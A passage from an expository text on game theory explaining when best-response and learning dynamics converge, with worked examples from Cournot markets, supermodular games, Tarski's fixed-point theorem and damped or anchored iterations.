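Ashkenazi-Golan and colleagues proved that such two-cycles are the normal outcome when two players have many actions and the potential of each profile is an independent random number. The chains are short. After player 1's first reply, the current potential is the highest of m − 1 random values, where m is the number of actions. Player 2 compares it with m − 2 new values. With a probability slightly above 1/2, none of them is higher and the chain stops at an equilibrium. If the chain continues, the current potential is the highest of a larger set of values, so the chance of stopping rises to about 2/3 at the next step and 3/4 at the one after. Together the two chains use only a few of the m actions, so when m is large they almost always stop at different equilibria. For large enough m, play reaches a two-cycle within 16 or 17 rounds with a probability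 of at least 99%.

Their simulations with 50 actions per player confirmed this and showed that the payoffs need not be identical, only highly correlated. With three players, by contrast, simultaneous best responses usually reached a pure equilibrium, in under 100 rounds when the correlation was at least 0.9. The same pattern held for four players. Simultaneous best responses were about a thousand times faster than softmax policy gradient, a learning method that shifts probabilities gradually, but settled at slightly lower payoffs.

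There is no proof yet for three or more players. Each player then responds to the actions of at least two others, so the run no longer splits into separate chains that can stop at different equilibria. This removes the cause of the two-player cycles but does not guarantee convergence. For example, if the coordination game gains a bystander who has one action that is always best and affects nobody else, it becomes a three-player potential game in which the two drivers still swap sides forever.

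### Firms that choose quantities

Antoine Augustin Cournot's 1838 model of competition has n firms that make the same product, and each chooses how much to produce. A strategy is a number from an interval instead of a point in a simplex. Suppose that the price is 100 minus total output and that each unit costs 1 to make. If the other firms together produce Q_−i, firm i's profit is (99 − Q_−i − q_i)q_i, and its best response is

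q_i = (99 − Q_−i)/2,

or 0 if this is negative. In the only equilibrium, each firm produces 99/(n + 1). A firm alone in the market would produce 49.5.

Let x_i be firm i's deviation from equilibrium. As long as all outputs stay positive, simultaneous best responses give

x_i′ = −½ Σ_{j≠i} x_j.

If all firms deviate by the same amount x, the next deviation is −(n − 1)x/2. If the deviations sum to 0, the other firms' deviations sum to −x_i, so firm i's deviation halves. The eigenvalues are therefore −(n − 1)/2, for equal deviations, and 1/2, which occurs n − 1 times, for deviations that sum to 0. The largest absolute value is 1/2 for two firms, 1 for three and 3/2 for four, so the contraction test holds only for two firms. The table shows each firm's output when all of them start at 20.

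| Round | Two firms | Three firms | Four firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 1 | 39.5 | 29.5 | 19.5 |
| 2 | 29.8 | 20 | 20.3 |
| 3 | 34.6 | 29.5 | 19.1 |
| 4 | 32.2 | 20 | 20.8 |
| 12 | 33.0 | 20 | 45.7 |
| 13 | 33.0 | 29.5 | 0 |
| 14 | 33.0 | 20 | 49.5 |
| 15 | 33.0 | 29.5 | 0 |

Four firms each start only 0.2 above their equilibrium output of 19.8, but each round of simultaneous updates multiplies the deviation by −1.5. In round 12 they produce so much that each firm's best response is to produce nothing. Each firm then responds to the others' zero output by producing the monopoly output of 49.5, and all four continue to alternate between 0 and 49.5.

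Economists usually credit the instability result to R. D. Theocharis, who published it around 1960. *The Cournot-Theocharis Problem Reconsidered*, by Cánovas, Puu and Ruiz, notes that Tord Palander had stated it in Swedish in 1939, under more general conditions. Palander's test for stability is that (n − 1) times the size of the slope of the best response must be below 1. Neither Theocharis nor Palander considered what happens once output hits zero. Cánovas and colleagues proved that, with equal costs and more than four firms, every start leads to the alternation between zero and monopoly output unless total output starts exactly at its equilibrium value. In that case the differences between the firms' outputs halve each round and play converges.

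Unequal costs allow other outcomes. Cánovas and colleagues give an example in which the price is 1 minus total output, three firms have a unit cost of 0.8 and a fourth has a unit cost of 0.2. If all four start with zero output, the cheap firm ends up alone in the market, producing 0.4. The price is then 0.6, which is below the other firms' unit cost, so they don't return.

Taking turns removes the instability for any number of firms, because the Cournot game is a potential game with

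Ψ(q) = 99 Σ_i q_i − Σ_i q_i² − Σ_{i<j} q_i q_j.

The slope of Ψ in q_i is 99 − 2q_i − Q_−i, which is also the slope of firm i's profit. The argument for finite games does not apply, since Ψ could keep rising by smaller and smaller amounts without play reaching an equilibrium. However, a best response that changes a firm's output by d raises Ψ by at least d². Because Ψ has a maximum, the squares of all the changes have a finite sum, so the changes shrink to 0. If the firms update in a fixed rotation, the gap between each firm's output and its best response therefore shrinks to 0 too. After their first turns, all firms produce between 0 and 49.5, so some subsequence of the output profiles converges. Every firm is best-responding at the limit of any such subsequence, so the limit is an equilibrium. Since there is only one equilibrium, the whole sequence converges to it.

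Four firms that start at zero and move in turn produce 49.5, 24.8, 12.4 and 6.2 in the first rotation. After the fifth rotation they produce 18.9, 19.9, 20.5 and 19.8, all within 1 of equilibrium.

### Four firms in the laboratory

Huck, Normann and Oechssler (2002), in *Stability of the Cournot Process*, tested whether people in a four-firm market produce these swings. They recruited 48 participants at Humboldt University in Berlin for twelve markets, which ran for 40 periods with the price and cost used above. After each period, participants learned the total output of the other three firms. To make best responses as likely as possible, the researchers provided an on-screen calculator that showed the most profitable quantity for any total a participant entered.

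In six of the markets, everyone could change output in every period. In the other six, each participant had a 1/3 chance of having to repeat their previous output. If everyone plays best responses, this inertia makes the process converge.

| Total output | Free to change every period | Inertia |
|---|---|---|
| Best-response prediction | alternates between 0 and 198 | converges to 79.2 |
| Average, last 20 periods | 84.0 | 82.6 |
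| Standard deviation, periods 1–20 | 13.6 | 16.4 |
| Standard deviation, periods 21–40 | 8.2 | 10.0 |

Output did not explode in either group. Both settled slightly above the equilibrium total, and the differences between them were not significant.

The participants did not follow the best-response map, so the experiment does not contradict the mathematics of that map. Only about 5% of their decisions matched the best response exactly, and more than a fifth moved away from it. In a regression for the markets without inertia, changes in output depended on the best response with a weight of 0.43 and on the average output of the other firms with a weight of 0.32. If all four firms put weight α on the best response and 1 − α on imitating the average, each period multiplies the deviation of total output from equilibrium by 1 − 5α/2, so the process is stable if α is below 4/5. Rescaling the two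 estimated weights to sum to 1 gives α of about 0.57 and a factor of about −0.43, which would explain the calm markets.

Other experiments agree less well. Huck and colleagues note that James Cox and Mark Walker (1998) ran two kinds of two-firm market, one stable in theory and one not. Play converged in the stable markets but was almost never near equilibrium in the unstable ones. In five-firm markets with unequal costs, Rassenti and colleagues found that total output converged but individual outputs did not. Huck and colleagues called for further experiments to explain why their result differed from Cox and Walker's.

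### Jacobi and Gauss–Seidel

Simultaneous and sequential updates correspond to two classical iterative methods for solving linear equations. Jacobi's method computes all the new values from the old ones, while the Gauss–Seidel method uses each new value as soon as it is available. *Policy Iteration for Linear-Quadratic Stochastic Differential Games with State- and Control-Dependent Noise* (Handwerker, Thömmes and colleagues, 2026) applies this comparison to games in which several players steer one noisy system. Each player's strategy is a set of gains, numbers that turn the system's current state into a control. To update, a player calculates the cost of the current strategies and uses it to improve the gains. The fixed points are the Nash equilibria that keep the system stable. Near such an equilibrium, the simultaneous update behaves like Jacobi's method and the sequential update like Gauss–Seidel,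 applied to the same matrix.

With two players, one sequential round advances the iteration as far as two simultaneous rounds, as with the logit map. This is because a simultaneous round moves each of the interleaved chains one link forward, while a sequential round moves a single chain two links.

With three players, the order of the turns can decide whether an equilibrium attracts at all. Handwerker and colleagues construct a game with one equilibrium for which the Jacobian of the simultaneous update is

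| | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| **next x₁** | 0 | −1/3 | 7/6 |
| **next x₂** | 7/6 | 0 | −1/3 |
| **next x₃** | −1/3 | 7/6 | 0 |

With simultaneous updates, the spectral radius is about 1.36, so play moves away from the equilibrium. If the players move in the order 1, 2, 3, the spectral radius is 8/27, about 0.30, and play converges quickly. In the order 1, 3, 2, it is about 2.00, and play diverges faster than with simultaneous updates. Starting the same rotation with a different player doesn't change the spectral radius, so these two cases cover all six orders.

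Cournot firms can update in any rotation because their game has a potential. The effect of one firm's output on another's marginal profit is the same in both directions, which makes the matrix of the equations symmetric. In the three-player example the effects differ, with −1/3 one way and 7/6 the other. Handwerker and colleagues also give a condition under which sequential updating is at least as good as simultaneous updating in every order. It is enough that the linearised simultaneous update does not increase distances in a weighted maximum norm, the kind used in the contraction test for several players.

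### Updates in no fixed order

Players may revise irregularly, some together, some alone and some only rarely. Jaggard, Lutz and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamics at the Boundary of Game Theory and Distributed Computing*, model this with a schedule that selects any set of players to revise at each step. A schedule is fair if every player revises infinitely often. They consider deterministic rules that ignore a player's own past actions and use only a fixed number of recent profiles (bounded recall). If play under such rules can settle at two or more profiles, then for some starting point and some fair schedule it never settles.

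Unique best responses satisfy these conditions, and play can settle at any pure equilibrium. So every finite game with unique best responses and at least two pure equilibria has a fair schedule under which best-response play never settles. This is true even of potential games.

In the proof for best responses, a profile is called committed if every fair schedule leads from it to the same equilibrium. If two committed profiles differ only in player i's action, they are committed to the same equilibrium, because i's best response does not depend on i's own action, and so letting i revise alone leads from both to the same next profile.

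Some profile must therefore be uncommitted. If every profile were committed, changing one action at a time would lead from one equilibrium to another through profiles that are all committed to the same equilibrium. This is impossible, because play that starts at an equilibrium stays there, so each equilibrium is committed to itself.

Next, from any uncommitted profile x, some schedule lets a given player i revise and still leaves play uncommitted. If not, letting any group that includes i revise at x would produce a committed profile. Adding one player to the group changes at most that player's action, so all these groups lead to the same equilibrium e. Now suppose that a group without i revises first and takes play from x to y. Had i joined in, play would have reached a profile v that differs from y only in i's action. If i revises alone next, the result is the same from y as from v, and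 it is committed to e because v is. So, as before, any group that includes i also leads from y to e. Repeating the argument shows that play is committed to e once i revises. Every fair schedule eventually selects i, so x is committed to e, a contradiction.

Going through the players in rotation now gives a fair schedule under which play keeps returning to uncommitted profiles. Play cannot return to an uncommitted profile from a committed one, such as an equilibrium, so it never reaches an equilibrium. It cannot settle at any other profile either, because every player eventually revises and at least one would have a better response.

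Jaggard and colleagues show that both restrictions on the rules are necessary. If players can use their own last action, each can keep repeating it, and play settles immediately wherever it starts. If players have unlimited memory, suppose player 2 copies player 1, and player 1 chooses β if player 2 has ever switched from α to β, and α otherwise. Play then always settles at (α, α) or (β, β), and both outcomes are possible.

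The theorem rules out only a guarantee that players converge under every update schedule. In a finite potential game with unique best responses, players who revise at random, as in the coordination example, still converge with probability 1.

The result also applies to Internet routing. The networks that make up the Internet choose routes with the Border Gateway Protocol, in which each network picks its preferred route given its neighbours' current choices. If two stable sets of routes exist, some timing of the updates keeps the routes changing forever. *Asynchronous best-reply dynamics* (Nisan, Schapira and Zohar, 2008) gives conditions under which best responses converge even if messages arrive late or not at all. Jaggard and colleagues proved that deciding whether a particular system settles under every fair schedule is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem that a computer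 can solve with a polynomial amount of memory.

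## Games in which best responses rise together

In the coordination game, the more likely one driver is to keep left, the more reason the other has to do the same. Games with this feature have a second kind of convergence guarantee, based on order instead of distance. Suppose we can rank each player's strategies from low to high, and no player responds to higher strategies from the others by choosing a lower one. Simultaneous updates from the lowest or the highest profile then move in one direction and, under a mild continuity condition, converge to an equilibrium. This holds even when the game has several equilibria, a case that contraction arguments cannot cover because a contraction has at most one fixed point.

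### Tarski's theorem

One profile is higher than another if it is at least as high for every player. In the square of points (p, q), (0.6, 0.9) is higher than (0.3, 0.4), but neither (0.6, 0.4) nor (0.3, 0.9) is higher than the other. These two have a least upper bound, (0.6, 0.9), which is the lowest point at least as high as both, and a greatest lower bound, (0.3, 0.4). A complete lattice is an ordered set in which every subset has both bounds, so the lattice itself has a lowest and a highest element.

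A map F is monotone if x ≤ y implies F(x) ≤ F(y). In *A lattice-theoretical fixpoint theorem and its applications*, Tarski (1955) proved that every monotone map from a complete lattice to itself has a smallest and a largest fixed point.

Let U be the set of points x with F(x) ≥ x, which contains the lowest element, and let u be the least upper bound of U. Every x in U satisfies x ≤ F(x) ≤ F(u), so F(u) is also an upper bound of U. Since u is the least upper bound, u ≤ F(u). Applying F to both sides gives F(u) ≤ F(F(u)), so F(u) belongs to U and F(u) ≤ u. Hence F(u) = u. Every fixed point belongs to U, so u is the largest fixed point. The same argument with the order reversed gives the smallest.

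The proof needs neither continuity nor convexity. The map that sends numbers below 1/2 to 0 and all others to 1 is discontinuous, so Brouwer's theorem does not cover it, but it is monotone and has fixed points at 0 and 1. The similar map without a fixed point, in the table of failed conditions, skips the diagonal by jumping down at 1/2, which a monotone map cannot do. The lattice may also be finite, so the theorem applies directly to pure strategies.

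### Strategic complements

A game has strategic complements if no player's best response falls when the others raise their strategies. The standard class is supermodular games, in which a player's gain from raising their strategy never shrinks when the others raise theirs. If a strategy has several components, raising one must also never reduce the gain from raising another. Milgrom and Roberts (1990), in *Rationalizability, Learning, and Equilibrium in Games with Strategic Complementarities*, list many economic examples. A firm gains more from a price rise when its competitors charge more, and a depositor has more reason to leave a bank when others are withdrawing.

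When the other players move higher, a player's highest and lowest best responses rise or stay the same. Let a be the player's highest best response to some profile. Against that profile, a does at least as well as every lower action, and it still does when the others move higher, because the gain from choosing a over a lower action does not shrink. The highest best response is then at least a. A similar argument covers the lowest best response. Both are therefore monotone maps, so Tarski's theorem gives a pure equilibrium.

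Whether a game qualifies can depend on how we rank the actions. In a Cournot market with two firms, each firm produces less when the other produces more. Vives and Vravosinos (2024) point out in *Strategic complementarity in games* that this game becomes supermodular if we reverse the order for one firm. The same is true of Chicken. Reversing orders doesn't work with three Cournot firms, because two of them must share the same ranking. It also doesn't work in matching pennies, where reversing one player's order only swaps the players' roles and leaves one best response falling.

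### Ordering mixed strategies

First-order stochastic dominance extends the ranking of actions to mixed strategies. One mixed strategy is higher than another if, for every action, it puts at least as much total probability on that action and the ones above it. With two actions, the strategy with more probability on the higher action is higher.

In a supermodular game, the advantage of a higher action over a lower one rises with the opponents' actions, so its expected value also rises when they shift probability towards higher actions. The logit map is therefore monotone too. The probability of each action relative to the one below it is exp(λ × its expected payoff advantage), and when all these ratios rise, probability shifts towards higher actions. *Stochastic Approximation, Cooperative Dynamics and Supermodular Games* (2010) credits Hofbauer and Sandholm with the general result, which also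 covers other smoothed responses.

If each player's actions lie on a single scale, the mixed strategies form a complete lattice. As *Mean Field Equilibrium in Dynamic Games with Complementarities* (2010) notes, the least upper bound of two distributions has the smaller of their cumulative probabilities at each point.

When actions vary on more than one scale, two mixed strategies may have no least upper bound. Suppose an action sets two switches. One strategy turns on the first switch half the time and never the second, and another does the reverse. Turning on both switches half the time and neither otherwise is higher than either strategy. So is always turning on exactly one, chosen by a fair coin. A least upper bound would have to be no higher than either of these, so it would leave both switches off at least half the time and never turn both on. It then could not turn on each switch at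 least half the time, as an upper bound must. *Monotone Comparative Statics without Lattices* (2019) shows that supermodular games still have a largest and a smallest equilibrium in such cases, and that both are pure.

### Updates from the lowest and highest profiles

Let x₀ be the lowest profile and F a monotone update map, with xₙ₊₁ = F(xₙ). Since x₀ is the lowest profile, x₁ ≥ x₀. Applying F to both sides gives x₂ ≥ x₁, then x₃ ≥ x₂, and so on. The iterates never decrease, and the strategy space is bounded, so they converge.

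The iterates from the lowest profile x₀ never exceed an equilibrium. If e is any fixed point, then x₀ ≤ e, so x₁ = F(x₀) ≤ F(e) = e, and the same holds at every later step. If the limit is a fixed point, it is therefore the smallest one. Likewise, the iterates from the highest profile fall to the largest fixed point.

Players using exact best responses should choose the lowest one when actions are rising and the highest one when actions are falling. On the way up in a finite game, each round raises at least one player's action until they reach an equilibrium, so two players with ten actions each need at most 18 rounds. Players who take turns reach the same equilibrium, because their actions still never fall and never exceed those in any equilibrium.

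The limit need not be a fixed point if F is discontinuous. On the numbers from 0 to 1, let F move x halfway to 1/2 if x is below 1/2, and halfway to 1 otherwise. F is monotone, and its only fixed point is 1. From 0, the iterates are 0.25, 0.375, 0.4375 and so on. They approach 1/2, which is not a fixed point because F(1/2) = 3/4.

Milgrom and Roberts rule this out by assuming that each player's payoff varies continuously with the others' strategies, so that a limit of best responses is also a best response, as in Nash's 1950 proof. Expected payoffs in finite games satisfy this condition.

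Players who repeatedly best-respond may reach the smallest equilibrium only if they start at or below it, or only if they start exactly there. In a search model that Milgrom and Roberts take from Peter Diamond, traders look for partners, and each trader gains more from effort when the others search harder. Suppose two traders choose efforts x and y between 0 and 1, and their payoffs are xy − x³/3 and yx − y³/3. Each trader's best response is the square root of the other's effort. If both start at 0, they stay there, but if both start at 0.01, their efforts rise to 0.1, 0.32, 0.56 and 0.75, and approach 1. Each trader's payoff is 2/3 at that equilibrium, compared with 0 at the smallest one. Milgrom and Roberts show more generally that the largest equilibrium is best for everyone when each player's payoff rises with the others' strategies.

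### The logit map in the coordination game

In the coordination game, left pays player 1 an expected 2q − 1 more than right, so the logit map with λ = 4 is

p′ = 1/(1 + exp(−4(2q − 1))),  q′ = 1/(1 + exp(−4(2p − 1))).

Each formula rises with the other player's probability, so the map is monotone. At a fixed point p and q must be equal, since if p were larger than q, the formulas would make q larger than p. Setting p = q and solving gives three fixed points, near 0.021, 0.5 and 0.979, so the map is not a contraction. The contraction test guarantees convergence in this game only for λ below 2.

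| Round | Start (1, 1) | Start (0, 0) | Start (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 1) | (0, 0) | (1, 0) |
| 1 | (0.9820, 0.9820) | (0.0180, 0.0180) | (0.0180, 0.9820) |
| 2 | (0.9793, 0.9793) | (0.0207, 0.0207) | (0.9793, 0.0207) |
| 3 | (0.9788, 0.9788) | (0.0212, 0.0212) | (0.0212, 0.9788) |
| 4 | (0.9788, 0.9788) | (0.0212, 0.0212) | (0.9788, 0.0212) |

From (1, 1) the probabilities fall to 0.979, and from (0, 0) they rise to 0.021. The formula's slope at both points is about 0.17, so each round removes about five sixths of the remaining error. Each player's regret at these points is at most about 0.02.

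Starting at (1, 0) leads to a permanent alternation in which each player's regret is about 0.94. This is the smoothed version of the two drivers who keep swapping sides. It does not contradict the argument from order, because one player's probability falls while the other's rises, so (1, 0) and the next profile are not comparable.

In each of the two interleaved runs, a probability above 1/2 converges to 0.979 and one below 1/2 converges to 0.021. The players therefore converge to the high equilibrium if both start above 1/2 and to the low one if both start below it. If they start on opposite sides of 1/2, they keep switching sides forever. They stay at 1/2 only when both start there.

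### Starts in between

Every starting profile lies between the lowest and the highest profile. A monotone map preserves this order, so after t rounds play still lies between the iterates that began at those two extremes. Milgrom and Roberts use these bounds to show that play ends up between the smallest and the largest equilibrium. If the game has only one equilibrium, play converges to it from every starting profile.

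Their result covers much more than simultaneous best responses. Let b be a player's lowest best response to the lowest profile, and let z be a strategy below b. Then b gives a strictly higher payoff than z against that profile, and the gain is at least as large against any higher profile. So b strictly dominates z, and the player can discard z. Each round of the iteration from the lowest and highest profiles therefore matches a round of discarding dominated strategies.

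A player therefore does not need to respond exactly to the last round. Milgrom and Roberts require only that each player eventually avoids strategies that are dominated given the range of the others' recent play. They apply this to price competition, where several common forms of demand, including linear demand, give a unique equilibrium. Any such adaptive rule then leads prices to that equilibrium.

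With several equilibria, the bounds can be too wide to be useful. *On sequences of iterations of increasing and continuous mappings on complete lattices* (Olszewski, 2021) considers two players who choose efforts between 0 and 1. Each receives the smaller of the two efforts minus c times their own, with c between 0 and 1, so the best response is to copy the other. Every pair of equal efforts is an equilibrium, and the bounds of Milgrom and Roberts are 0 and 1. But players who start at 0.2 and 0.9 swap these values forever. Olszewski's bounds depend on the starting point, and here they are 0.2 and 0.9. To find them in general, he takes the highest and lowest levels to which play keeps returning and applies the best-response map repeatedly to each until it settles at an equilibrium.

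In *On the equilibrium lattice of supermodular games*, Neary (2026) constructs similar bounds for players with two actions and unique best responses. First, only players who want to move down revise, until none remain, and then only those who want to move up. The result is the smallest equilibrium that turn-taking can reach from the starting profile. Reversing the order of the phases gives the largest. Neary proves that the interval between these two equilibria can only shrink as play continues, however many players revise at once.

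In Neary's example, six players sit on a network. Player 2 is linked to players 3, 4 and 6, player 4 is also linked to player 5, and player 6 is also linked to player 1. Each player prefers b if more than 60% of their neighbours choose it, and a otherwise. Players 1 and 3 start with a and the rest with b, so the interval initially runs from everyone choosing a to everyone choosing b. If all six revise simultaneously, player 3 switches to b in the first round, and players 2 to 5 then choose b for ever. Players 1 and 6 keep copying each other's previous action, so they swap actions every round. After one round, the interval's endpoints are two equilibria that differ only in what players 1 and 6 do. The bounds therefore determine what players 2 to 5 do from then on, even though play never converges.

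### Two agents bidding for one buyer

Heymann (2025), in *Side-by-side first-price auctions with imperfect bidders*, applies these ideas to online advertising. A buyer hires two agents to bid in the same first-price auctions, in which the winner pays their own bid. The agents may have access to different suppliers, but when they meet in one auction they bid against each other. Each agent chooses a bid b, which random noise then multiplies. Agent 1's payoff is

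(v − b) · Q(b) · F(b),

where v is the buyer's value, Q(b) is the chance of beating all outside bidders and F(b) is the chance of beating agent 2.

The agents take turns choosing a best response. If each agent's best response rises with the other's bid, the process converges from every starting bid, not just from the lowest and highest. Agent 2's starting bid determines all later bids, and because bids are single numbers, agent 2's second bid can always be compared with its first. If the second is higher, all later bids rise, and if it is lower, they all fall. Both agents' bids stay between 0 and v, so they converge, and because payoffs are continuous, the limit is an equilibrium.

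Heymann derives the rising responses from the assumption that the logarithm of the noise's distribution function is concave, but this is not quite enough. An agent's chance of beating the other depends on the ratio of its bid to the other's, and the percentage by which a 1% higher bid improves this chance must not grow as the ratio rises. Lognormal noise, which Heymann gives as a typical case, meets this condition.

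For example, suppose v = 1 and an agent who bids b beats the outside bidders with probability b and beats a partner who bids c with probability exp(−c/b). If the partner bids 0, the agent's best bid is 1/2. If agent 2 starts at 0, the successive bids are 0.500, 0.640, 0.663 and 0.666, approaching 2/3. If agent 2 starts at 1, they are 0.707, 0.672 and 0.667. The buyer's own agents thus push each other's bids up by a third, from 1/2 to 2/3.

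Heymann proves that the equilibrium is unique. If there were several equilibria, Tarski's theorem would give a smallest and a largest. Let α > 1 be the largest ratio of an agent's bid in the largest equilibrium to its bid in the smallest, and suppose that this ratio belongs to agent 1. Agent 2's bid is then at most α times as high in the largest equilibrium as in the smallest. But multiplying agent 2's bid by α raises agent 1's response by a factor of less than α, because the buyer's value stays the same. This contradicts the choice of α. Because the equilibrium is unique, both interleaved runs end at the same bids, so simultaneous updates also converge.

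There can be more than one equilibrium if the noise has an upper limit. Heymann's example has v = 1, with both the noise factor and the highest outside bid uniform between 0 and 1. Any common bid between 1/2 and 2/3 is an equilibrium, because the best response to a bid in this range is to match it. Two agents who start at 0.55 and 0.6 settle after one move if they take turns, but swap bids forever if they update simultaneously.

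## Damped updates and look-ahead updates

The two agents who bid 0.55 and 0.6 swap bids forever if each jumps to the other's old bid. If each moves only halfway, both bid 0.575 after one round and stay there. This is a damped update. For an update map F and a fraction α above 0 and at most 1, it is

x_{t+1} = (1 − α) x_t + α F(x_t).

Damping doesn't change the fixed points, because x = (1 − α)x + αF(x) holds exactly when F(x) = x. The new profile is a weighted average of two profiles, so it stays in the strategy space, which is convex.

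### Which fixed points damping can stabilise

If F has the Jacobian J at a fixed point, the damped update has the Jacobian (1 − α)I + αJ. The eigenvectors stay the same, and each eigenvalue μ becomes

1 − α + αμ.

This number lies on the line segment from 1 to μ in the complex plane. Its squared size is

1 − 2α(1 − Re μ) + α²|1 − μ|²,

where Re μ is the real part of μ. The result is below 1 exactly when

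α < 2(1 − Re μ) / |1 − μ|².

Some positive α satisfies this if and only if Re μ is below 1. With several eigenvalues, every real part must be below 1, and α must be below the smallest threshold.

Damping therefore corrects overshooting, where μ is negative, and rotation, where μ is imaginary, however large μ is. It cannot help when a deviation grows without changing direction. In the coordination game with the logit map at λ = 4, the eigenvalues at the centre are 2 and −2. A half step changes them to 1.5 and −0.5. Drivers who start on exactly opposite sides then converge to the centre instead of swapping forever, but any small shift by both towards the same side grows by half each round.

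If the fixed-point index is −1, damping cannot stabilise the point, because J has a real eigenvalue greater than 1. The index is −1 when det(I − J) is negative. This determinant is the product of 1 − μ over the eigenvalues μ of J, and each complex-conjugate pair contributes a positive factor, so the determinant can be negative only if some real μ exceeds 1.

Caruso, Ceparano and Morgan (2020), in *Best response algorithms in ratio-bounded games*, show that moving away from the best response sometimes works when damping fails. In one of their examples, two players choose any real numbers, and the payoffs are −x₁² + 4x₁x₂ and −x₂² + 6x₁x₂. Player 1's best response is 2x₂ and player 2's is 3x₁, so if player 2 responds first and player 1 second, player 1's number grows sixfold per round. If player 1 moves only a fraction α of the way to the best response, the number still grows, by a factor of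 1 + 5α. But if α is between −2/5 and 0, play converges to the equilibrium at zero, and α = −1/5 brings player 1's number to zero in one round.

Stepping backward works only if every eigenvalue has a real part above 1. If the same two players moved simultaneously, the eigenvalues would be about 2.45 and −2.45, and neither forward nor backward steps would converge. In a finite game, a backward step could also leave the strategy space.

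### Three maps with damping

The map f(x) = 1 − x has slope −1, so damping changes the slope to 1 − 2α. At α = 1/2 the slope is 0, so a half step from any x lands on (x + (1 − x))/2 = 1/2, the fixed point.

In the Cournot game with n firms, simultaneous best responses have the eigenvalues −(n − 1)/2 and 1/2. Damping turns them into 1 − α(n + 1)/2 and 1 − α/2, so the equilibrium attracts if

α < 4/(n + 1).

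With four firms, the damped updates converge only if α is below 0.8, and this limit falls as the number of firms increases. With α = 0.5, four firms that start at zero output produce 24.75 each, then 18.56, then 20.11, and approach 19.8. If the firms start with unequal outputs, the best choice is α = 4/(n + 2), and each round then leaves a fraction n/(n + 2) of the error.

The logit map in matching pennies has the eigenvalues iλ and −iλ at the centre. After damping, their squared size is (1 − α)² + α²λ², which is below 1 if

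α < 2/(1 + λ²).

At λ = 3, the step must be below 0.2. The fastest local convergence comes from half the threshold.

| λ | Largest α allowed | Fastest α | Rounds to cut a small error tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 21 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 44 |
| 10 | 0.0198 | 0.0099 | 463 |

In asymmetric matching pennies, the logit equilibrium at λ = 10 has a regret of only 0.02, but undamped simultaneous logit updates move away from it because their eigenvalues there are about ±11.5i. Damping makes the equilibrium attracting once α is below about 0.015, but the number of rounds needed to converge grows roughly with the square of λ.

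These thresholds are local. For a guarantee from every start, let L be a bound on how much F stretches Euclidean distances, and let β be a number such that

(F(x) − F(y)) · (x − y) ≤ β ‖x − y‖²

for all x and y, where the dot multiplies matching coordinates and adds the results. If β is below 1, expanding the square shows that the damped map is a contraction whenever

α < 2(1 − β) / (1 − 2β + L²).

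This is the eigenvalue rule with β in place of the real part of μ and L in place of the size of μ. Caruso and colleagues use it for two-player games with unrestricted strategies, where only player 1 damps their updates. For the logit map in matching pennies, L = λ and β = λ/2 are valid. At λ = 1.5, the iteration converges from every starting point if α is below 0.28, while the local rule allows steps up to 0.61.

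### Nonexpansive maps

A map is nonexpansive if it never increases the distance between two points. The identity, rotations and f(x) = 1 − x are examples. Iterating such a map may not converge, but the Krasnoselskii–Mann theorem gives conditions under which damped iteration does. If F is a nonexpansive map from a compact convex set to itself, the damped iterates converge to a fixed point from every starting point, provided that the sum of α_t(1 − α_t) over all rounds is infinite. Any constant α strictly between 0 and 1 satisfies this condition, and so do step sizes that shrink slowly enough.

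For Euclidean distance and a constant α, the proof is short. Let x* be a fixed point and let r_t = ‖x_t − F(x_t)‖, the residual, be the distance that an undamped step would cover. For any vectors a and b,

‖(1 − α)a + αb‖² = (1 − α)‖a‖² + α‖b‖² − α(1 − α)‖a − b‖².

Take a = x_t − x* and b = F(x_t) − x*. Since F is nonexpansive, b is no longer than a, so

‖x_{t+1} − x*‖² ≤ ‖x_t − x*‖² − α(1 − α) r_t².

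Each round reduces the squared distance to x* by at least α(1 − α)r_t². The total reduction cannot exceed the initial squared distance, so the residuals shrink to 0. Because the set is compact, some subsequence of the iterates converges, and its limit z satisfies F(z) = z. The distance to z never increases either, so the whole sequence converges to z.

The argument also gives a rate, because the residual never rises from one round to the next. In any norm, as Cominetti, Soto and Vaisman proved in *On the rate of convergence of Krasnosel'skiĭ-Mann iterations* (2012), the residual after n rounds is at most

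D / √(π Σ α_i(1 − α_i)),

where D is the diameter of the set and the sum runs over the n rounds. Their proof bounds the distance between two iterates by the chance that a hare reaches its burrow before a fox catches it, when each animal stumbles at hurdle i with probability α_i. With half steps the bound is about 1.13 D/√n, so it takes about 12,700 rounds to guarantee a residual of 1% of the diameter.

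Pulling play back towards its starting point does better. Halpern's iteration, also called anchoring, is

x_n = (1 − β_n) x₀ + β_n F(x_{n−1}),

with weights β_n that rise towards 1. Bravo, Cominetti and Lee (2026), in *Minimax-optimal Halpern iterations for Lipschitz maps*, report that β_n = n/(n + 1) gives a residual of at most 2δ/(n + 1) in Euclidean distance, where δ is the distance from the start to a fixed point. That guarantees 1% of the diameter within 199 rounds. The map 1 − x attains this bound. Its first anchored iterate is exactly 1/2, but the anchor then pulls play off the fixed point again, and after every even number of rounds n the residual is exactly 2δ/(n + 1).

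Both results assume a nonexpansive map, but Nash's map is not nonexpansive in any norm, because its eigenvalues at the equilibrium of matching pennies, 1 ± i, have absolute value √2. Their real part is exactly 1, which is why smaller steps did not stop the outward spiral. For maps that stretch distances by a factor of up to ρ > 1, Bravo and colleagues prove that the best anchored iteration brings the residual down to at most D(1 − 1/ρ) in the limit. For ρ = √2, this bound is 29% of the diameter D, so it gives little information about where the equilibrium is.

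The logit map in matching pennies at λ = 1 is nonexpansive. Iterating it without damping takes about 15,000 rounds to reduce the deviation x to 0.01, while half steps take about 14.

### Monotone games

Whether small steps succeed often depends on how the players' incentives respond to a change in play. Let v_i(x) be the gradient of player i's payoff with respect to that player's own strategy. In a finite game, it is the list of expected payoffs u_i(a, x_−i), one for each action. A game is monotone if

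Σ_i (v_i(x) − v_i(y)) · (x_i − y_i) ≤ 0

for all profiles x and y. When play moves from y to x, the resulting changes in incentives, added over the players, never favour going further in the same direction.

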